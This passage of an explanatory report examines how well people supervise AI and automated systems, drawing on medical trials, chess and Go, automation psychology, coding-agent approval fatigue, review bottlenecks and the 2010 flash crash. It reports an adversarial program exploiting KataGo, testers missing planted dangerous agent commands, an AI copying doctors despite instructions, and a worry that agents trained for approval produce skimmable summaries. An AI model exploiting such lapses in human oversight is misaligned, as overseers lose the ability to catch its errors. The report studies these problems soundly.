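| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Medical cases, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% | +10 | −2 |
| Medical cases, doctor first | 75% | 87% | 82% | +7 | −5 |

The doctors with AI did not score significantly below the AI alone, but the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's own answers, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of a few points. The trial gives good evidence that doctors do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but no evidence that the two together do better than either alone (synergy).

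The AI mostly helped by preventing very poor answers. Among doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw it. At least one doctor also corrected the AI, which had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever.

A second opinion is most useful if it is independent of the first, and the AI's often wasn't. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the AI went first with 29 in which the doctor did. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3 per cent of cases when the AI went first and 48 per cent when the doctor did. The AI seems to have copied from the doctors, even though the researchers had instructed it to ignore what the doctor had written.

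The trial took place in December 2024 and January 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models. Its cases were written summaries, so somebody had already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job. Everett and colleagues note that the format may also favour models that learned from similar texts.

In a wider review, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. They analysed data from 52 studies in clinical settings and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieve their full potential. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they judged the case first. A later section covers mammography, where hospitals can divide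 the cases between the AI and radiologists.

### The *JAMA* dispute

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes it in full. The four writers start from the premise that language models already match or beat doctors at taking histories, making diagnoses, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing several chronic diseases. Their second premise is that an AI that is consistently better than people alone is also better than people and AI together, for which they cite the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. They conclude that a doctor who stays in or on the loop to correct the AI will probably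 make its care worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work, and maybe much of it, by 2030.

At least three of the four people who wrote the *JAMA* essay have commercial interests in this field. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic, describes these interests. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a primary-care company that uses AI and would benefit if regulators stopped requiring a human in the loop. His father, Vinod Khosla, invested in Curai Health and was an early investor in OpenAI. Emanuel, a bioethicist and health policy expert, is also a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in health care. Baker-Butler is Emanuel's research assistant. *JAMA* printed their biographies, but its press release wrongly called the essay a peer-reviewed study. The American Medical Association, which rejects the essay's conclusion,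 also has an interest because it represents doctors.

Some of the comparisons behind the first premise are lopsided. According to Medical Economics, the essay cites a Microsoft system that reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but those doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. It also cites a Google system, AMIE, that specialists rated above doctors across 159 simulated consultations. Another study it cites, a randomised trial from 2023, involved real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial compared the AI with standard care, so it doesn't show what would have happened if a doctor had checked the AI's doses.

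The second premise goes beyond what the meta-analysis supports. The figure of −0.54 is an average over very different tasks, and results varied widely. It also comes almost entirely from studies of humans in the loop, so it can't show that a doctor on the loop would do harm. The essay attributes the harm to doctors' distrust of algorithms and to the loss of skills they no longer practise. Both have more to do with the psychology of supervision, which the next section covers.

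Critics have focused on the evidence about patients. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected that many of the cited studies are unblinded simulations. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the essay's forecast concerned the next four years. Whyte also told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

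In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji pointed out that hospitals have spent decades measuring processes, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test, and have learned that better processes don't always make patients healthier. He cited a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. In the terms used earlier, accuracy on a written case is a proxy objective for the patient's health.

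Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts more of the essay. He agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone gives it well-chosen facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But patients usually don't know which facts matter. He pointed to an Oxford study in which AI was much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a clinical summary.

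Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that the Oxford participants were describing somebody else's case and lost details. One turned "the worst headache of my life" into a bad headache, which a real patient would not have done. They also cite a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended a treatment. The doctors who then saw the patients could read the AI's recommendations, but their own were still worse.

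That study is better evidence for the essay than anything based on simulated patients, because the AI had to gather the facts itself. But it measures the quality of recommendations, not whether patients got better. Doctors who could read the AI's advice also may not have read it. If they didn't, the result shows more about what doctors do when they ignore an AI than when they check one.

AI has also done well on real records in emergency medicine. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues, who gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the triage notes from 76 real cases in a Boston emergency department. The model's diagnosis was right or very close in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for two senior doctors. Its lead over the better doctor amounts to about nine patients. A nurse or doctor had written the notes,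 so the model still depended on people to observe the patients.

There is now decent evidence that AI matches or beats doctors at diagnosis from a written record, but only weak evidence that doctors add to its accuracy on such cases. Researchers do not yet know whether patients would do better if doctors stopped checking. To find out, they would have to assign real patients at random to a doctor, an AI or both, and follow their health. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and that rules on liability, regulation and payment limit how far anyone can test AI alone in clinics.

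### Chess and Go

People on both sides of this argument cite chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Medical Economics, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers.

Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes a 2005 online chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Teams of people and computers beat the strongest computers playing alone. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won the event, ahead of grandmasters who had computers of their own. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the machines. They would have lost badly to their own software, so their win shows that a weaker partner does not always worsen the stronger one's play.

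The evidence that the advantage had gone by 2017 is weaker, because few such tournaments took place, but the claim is very plausible. Correspondence chess players are allowed to consult computers, and their top games now nearly always end in draws, which suggests that the person rarely adds enough to win. Human help was valuable until the software improved enough not to need it, so a finding about a human working with an AI may be out of date within a few years.

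Chess is unusually favourable to computers because the program has complete information about the position, the rules never change, and both players know the result within hours. In medicine or lending, by contrast, the doctor or loan officer may know something that nobody entered into the system.

A Go program can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though human amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked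 on the project, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's record in ordinary games didn't reveal this weakness, because ordinary opponents don't play in the way that exploits it. A person watching a game against an opponent who did could have seen the danger and, if allowed to override KataGo, saved the ring of stones. That person would need to leave KataGo's other moves alone, since nearly every other correction would make its play worse. The weakness was also found only because somebody searched for it. Such a search is more likely for a program that grants loans, which fraudsters can profit from deceiving, than for one that identifies birds.

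### Research without an answer key

Games, bird pictures and diagnostic cases all come with a standard for judging the answer, but in open-ended research, part of the job is deciding what would count as a good answer. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI agent to find out why a language model makes more mistakes on long documents. The agent writes working code and completes its experiments, but it tests only two-page documents, so its result doesn't answer the question.

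The result would pass an evaluation based only on whether the code worked and the experiments were complete, but a researcher who knew the subject would reject it. A person's check can therefore catch an error here that the score does not reflect.

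## Why is supervising an automated system hard for people?

A person supervising an automated system can catch its errors only if they are paying attention and know the subject well enough to recognise them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation undermines both conditions. Engineers were then handing routine control to computers and keeping people on hand for emergencies. Her five-page paper reports no experiment, but much of the later research on supervision tests some part of it.

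### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who think of people as slow and unreliable automate whatever they can, which is usually the easier work. The operator keeps the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, and also has to watch the computer and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while novices overshoot and the output swings around the target. Someone who has spent years watching a computer do the work may perform like a novice again. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. They may not even know what the plant is doing when they have to take over. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before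 taking over to get a feel for the process, which is impossible for someone who has to answer an alarm within seconds.

When a computer can't control a process and an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but has neither.

Watching an automated system is hard because people can't concentrate for long on a screen where almost nothing happens. The system therefore needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, using more information in less time, so the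 operator can't check each decision as it happens, only whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also expected the problem to get worse, because the first people to supervise automated plants had learned to run them by hand, which their successors would not have done. A lender that automated its approvals this year could still call on officers who had read thousands of files, but in twenty years it might have no such officers left.

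All of this is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effects are.

### Automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

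| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from bad advice, because good advice presumably raised the scores in the middle column. A real product whose suggestions were wrong 30 per cent of the time would be unacceptable. A more reliable one would mislead radiologists less often, but they might trust it more when it was wrong.

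People who have been taught about the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in some of ChatGPT's suggestions to one group. About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every doctor had completed the training, the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

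### Vigilance

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they started to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, then got only slightly worse.

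Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that nobody can watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, since the volunteers still caught more than 70 per cent of the pointer's double jumps at the end. But those jumps came every two and a half minutes on average, while a good automated system might fail once a year, and people miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool, as a baggage screener searches for a weapon. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

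### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system, understanding why, and anticipating what will happen next. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects it by giving people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. They varied how much of the decision the program made before it failed.

In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the automation failed. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept beforehand. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people process information passively when they only receive a program's decisions. They measured the slower decisions directly but inferred this explanation from the pattern of results.

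### Loss of skill

The best-known recent evidence on how automation affects skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen, and the doctors used it for some procedures but not others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

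Before doctors began using a tool that points out possible adenomas, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After the tool was introduced, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients when working without it, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors may have become used to waiting for the tool's prompts.

The study was observational, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in detection. Workload changed, because the centres performed 1,382 procedures in the three months after the tool arrived, including those with AI. Even with the tool, doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before it arrived. Since such tools usually raise detection, the patients may have been healthier or the doctors busier. Three months is a short time for an experienced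 doctor to lose a skill, so the doctors may have been less attentive rather than less able. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have both groups work unaided.

### The cost of a higher degree of automation

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree counted as higher if the machine took over more of a function, or if it chose and carried out actions rather than only gathering and analysing information. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how consistently one ranking rises or falls as another rises.

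More automation improved performance while the system worked (average tau of 0.51). When the system failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation performed worse (−0.34) and had lower situation awareness (−0.29). The harm was most likely when the automation chose actions as well as analysing information. Only nine of the experiments measured a return to manual control, so the estimate for failures is much less certain than the one for normal operation.

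This trade-off can still favour automation. Suppose that more automation gains *G* on each day the system works and loses an extra *L* on each day it fails, and that it fails on a fraction *p* of days. It is better on average if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pL*, or *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain is $1,000 a day and a failure costs an extra $1 million, automation comes out ahead only if the system fails on fewer than about one day in a thousand. Bainbridge's argument implies that as engineers make a system more reliable, the chance of failure, *p*, falls, but the extra cost of each failure, *L*, may rise because the operators get less practice.

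The experiments do not fully agree about which parts of a task are risky to automate. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which tested 30 people, found that automating the final step, carrying out a decision, helped most in normal operation but made recovery harder after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about such experiments apply here too, since they argue that complex plants are essentially unpredictable and fundamentally different from simple systems.

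### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its speed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to take over at night, at 35,000 feet.

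The aircraft would probably have kept flying safely if the crew had held its attitude and engine power steady. Instead, one co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain came back to the cockpit but could not work out the problem in time. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

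French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. This is very close to what Bainbridge described. The automation did the routine flying, and the co-pilots had to take over the hard part, which they had never practised, with no time to work out what was happening.

The aircraft's design made things worse. The computers ignored extremely low speed readings, so the stall warning stopped when the stall was at its deepest. It came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way and kept control, so the accident was not inevitable once the autopilot had handed over. A single accident also can't be used to estimate how many accidents autopilots prevent.

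### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as finding a bug, editing the code and running the tests. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, which puts the user in the loop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users have to judge the safety of each step while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces text faster than they can read it. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

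Mitchell and colleagues also think the problem could reinforce itself. If companies train agents to win approval, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later requests will become harder to judge. They argue for this in a position paper but do not measure the fatigue or the feedback loop. Some of the research they cite is only distantly related to supervising agents, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

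Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence from the AI company's own coding agent. Users approved 97 per cent of its requests for permission but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it showed them. The 97 per cent figure doesn't prove that anyone was careless, because an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request was safe. But users started a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission requests altogether, which took them out of the loop.

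Anthropic also paid for an experiment that avoids the problem with the approval rate. In each of 1,053 testers' sessions, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests.

That decline looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than following each person over time. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 of them. The testers were not working on their own code, and a developer with something to lose might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the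 same commands, would replace most requests by default. Even so, testers missed dangerous commands so often that it would be surprising if real users caught most of them.

### Better jobs and interfaces

Some researchers reply that organisations have given supervisors a badly designed job. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with expertise in psychology or computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues turned the participants' comments into twelve design considerations, including ways to give reviewers a clearer role and more contact with colleagues,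 but the workshops did not test whether these help reviewers catch more errors.

The evidence for breaks is stronger. Mackworth found that volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest stayed about as accurate as they were at the start. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation for people who supervise agents, along with regular work without AI to maintain their skills. Bainbridge likewise suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them.

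Designers can also leave the last step to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer fired the weapon. Pilots who kept control of firing responded faster on a monitoring task. This fits the finding that automation does the most harm once it chooses actions, but a faster response does not mean that the pilots would have caught a wrongly identified target.

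Asking people to think harder about an AI's answer has had mixed results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time. Half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but no more accurate overall, presumably because it also made them doubt some correct answers. In a second experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

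Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. In the medical trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who did this scored slightly lower than doctors who saw the AI's opinion first. But that trial measured average accuracy with a strong AI, so the method might still help when the AI is wrong.

An organisation can also plant known errors to check that its reviewers are paying attention, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors to decide when someone needs a break or more training. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Planted errors would be safer if reviewers knew about them in advance and learned immediately afterwards which ones were fake, but managers could still misuse the scores to judge employees' performance.

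The strongest test of a remedy for automation bias among doctors is a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI worked through six cases with a ChatGPT recommendation for each, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

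The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light's rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. Doctors may have examined the doubtful cases more carefully, or they may just have trusted the light instead of ChatGPT. In that case, they would be no better protected when all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT and the light stayed green.

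## What does waiting for human approval cost?

Even an alert reviewer who knows the subject takes time. In the lender's invented figures, an applicant waits two days for an officer's answer and one second for the model's, but the calculation that followed left out the value of a faster answer.

Waiting for human approval can cause three problems. A correction can arrive too late to fit the situation. Cases can pile up when they arrive nearly as fast as somebody can review them. And when software speeds up only part of a job, the part left to people limits how fast the whole job can go. Calculating the effect of each problem separately is useful because they have different remedies. For example, hiring a second reviewer can almost eliminate a queue, but it doesn't make either reviewer react faster.

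### Late corrections

People often overcorrect when a shower responds slowly. They turn the tap towards hot, feel no change and turn it further. Then the hot water arrives and scalds them, and they turn the tap too far the other way. Turning it a little at a time would avoid the swings, but the water would take longer to reach a comfortable temperature.

Engineers describe this with a simple equation. Let *x(t)* be the error at time *t*, such as the number of degrees by which the water is too cold. A controller corrects the error at a rate *K*, but it responds to the error as it was *T* seconds ago:

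d*x*/d*t* = −*K* *x*(*t* − *T*).

A larger *K* always removes the error faster when there is no delay, but with a delay *T* the error dies away only if *KT* < π/2, or about 1.57. At this limit, the error swings by a constant amount, as in *x* = cos(*ωt*). Its rate of change, −*ω* sin(*ωt*), must equal −*K* cos(*ωt* − *ωT*). The two match when *ωT* = π/2 and *ω* = *K*, which gives *KT* = π/2. Above that limit, each swing is bigger than the last.

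A person who takes one second to notice an error and respond must therefore keep *K* below 1.57 per second. An automatic controller with a ten-millisecond delay has a limit of 157 per second, so it can correct errors about a hundred times as fast. In practice both would stay well below their limits, because at the limit the error never settles.

The equation assumes that the delay is constant, that the correction is proportional to the error, and that the error doesn't change unless someone acts on it. Some errors grow by themselves, which makes delay more dangerous. If an uncorrected error doubles every *d* seconds, a controller of this kind can't stabilise the process at any correction rate once its delay exceeds about 1.44*d*. A person correcting in this way with a one-second delay therefore can't stabilise a process whose error doubles every half second. But people can also anticipate,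 which the equation doesn't account for. A driver slows down before a bend, and the experienced plant operators whom Bainbridge described could bring a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps.

### Queues

Suppose applications reach one of the lender's officers at random, and the officer clears 12 an hour on average. If *λ* applications arrive per hour, the average time from an application's arrival to the officer's decision, in hours, is

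*W* = 1 / (12 − *λ*).

| Applications arriving per hour | Share of the officer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.8 | 98% | 5 hours |

A queue forms even though the officer can keep up on average, because the officer can't use idle time from a quiet spell to process applications that arrive in a busy one. If 12 or more applications arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing.

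The formula assumes that applications arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times vary widely around five minutes (following an exponential distribution), and that no applicant gives up. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average wait at 11.8 arrivals an hour would be about two and a half hours instead of five. The formula also gives a long-run average. A queue this close to full capacity takes many weeks of work to build up, so an officer who cleared the backlog every evening would see shorter waits. The steep rise near full capacity doesn't depend on these details.

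The lender could hire a second officer to share the queue. With 11.8 applications an hour, this would cut the average time from five hours to under seven minutes, although each officer would be idle for about half the day. Or the first officer could spend four minutes on each application instead of five, which would cut the average to 19 minutes at no extra cost in wages. A manager who watches only the lender's records of waiting times couldn't tell from them whether the lost minute mattered, and so will tend to prefer the quicker reviews.

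### Automating part of a job

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the work that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to any job that software does in part. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and software can do 80 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but people still need 20 hours for the rest, so the project takes 28 hours and runs about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast software would make it only 5 times faster. People's share of the total time has risen from a fifth to more than two-thirds, so halving the time they need would save 10 hours, while doubling the software's speed would save only 4.

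In Amdahl's law, the amount of human work is fixed. If faster software also produces more for people to check, and their work grows from 20 hours to 30, the project takes 38 hours and is only 2.6 times faster. A team can run several projects at once, with the software working on one while a person reviews another. But a person who must spend 20 hours on each project still can't finish more than one every 20 hours.

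### Software companies in 2026

Software development is a good place to test this, because AI agents now write a lot of code and the tools record every step. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before somebody merges it into the main version.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase came from AI. The researchers' main estimate, which excludes the effect of company-wide changes, is that AI made each developer about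 1.5 times as productive on this measure.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the company coped mainly by reviewing less.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
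| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the shares in the table apply to the growth in volume, the total number of pull requests with a written comment rose about 1.7-fold, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. People's capacity for careful review therefore seems to have grown with the number of reviewers, with almost no increase from AI.

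Waiting times followed the same pattern. Before the surge, 90 per cent of pull requests with a substantive human review were finished within about 63 hours. This time rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped substantive human review.

Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them, compared with other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This is the less favourable case of Amdahl's calculation, in which automation adds to the human part of the job. The extra time arose mostly after the first human review, so the delay wasn't only time spent waiting for a reviewer.

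Although the company reviewed less, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers who had merged AI-written code were not disproportionately busy fixing bugs afterwards. These results are mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that the measures miss outages, undetected bugs and code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so they treat its gains as an upper bound.

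Open-source projects show even less sign of careful review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests (proposed code changes) written by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review, and that they were closed faster than those written by a person or an AI alone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in AI research code from 224 organisations, the review rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points below the rate for others. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

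Amdahl's law is right about which part of the job limits overall speed, but these organisations cut that part, and some of the speed they gained came from dropping checks. A company that reports only how much code it merges would count all of that speed as a productivity gain.

Merged code is itself a proxy for useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

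| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people still reviewing the code and deciding what to release. They summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. If human effort became 10 per cent more expensive relative to AI output, developers would increase the ratio of AI output to human effort by only about 2.5 per cent. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of zero, where no amount of extra code can make up for a missing reviewer. At 0.25, AI output can replace a little human effort, but the total gain still has an upper limit.

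Human bottlenecks fit these figures well, but there are other possible explanations. AI tools may write longer code for the same purpose, which would inflate the top row. Developers may also put more into each release, in which case the bottom row understates the gain. Part of the limit may also be user demand, which faster review wouldn't change. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

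OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI has an interest in showing progress. Applying Amdahl's law requires the number of hours researchers spend directing and correcting agents, but OpenAI counts interventions without giving their length, which could be anything from a ten-second reply to an afternoon of debugging.

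Anthropic has described the same problem in its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there as its model writes more code, which the company calls an example of Amdahl's law. This is the company's own account and includes no measurement of the delay, but it agrees with what He and colleagues measured elsewhere.

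### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets show what can happen when automated systems act without waiting for human approval. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, then recovered much of the loss.

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It traces the fall to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the company set an algorithm to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Heavier trading therefore made the algorithm sell faster,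 even if other traders were only passing the same contracts around.

Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' figures. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion, into a market short of buyers. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

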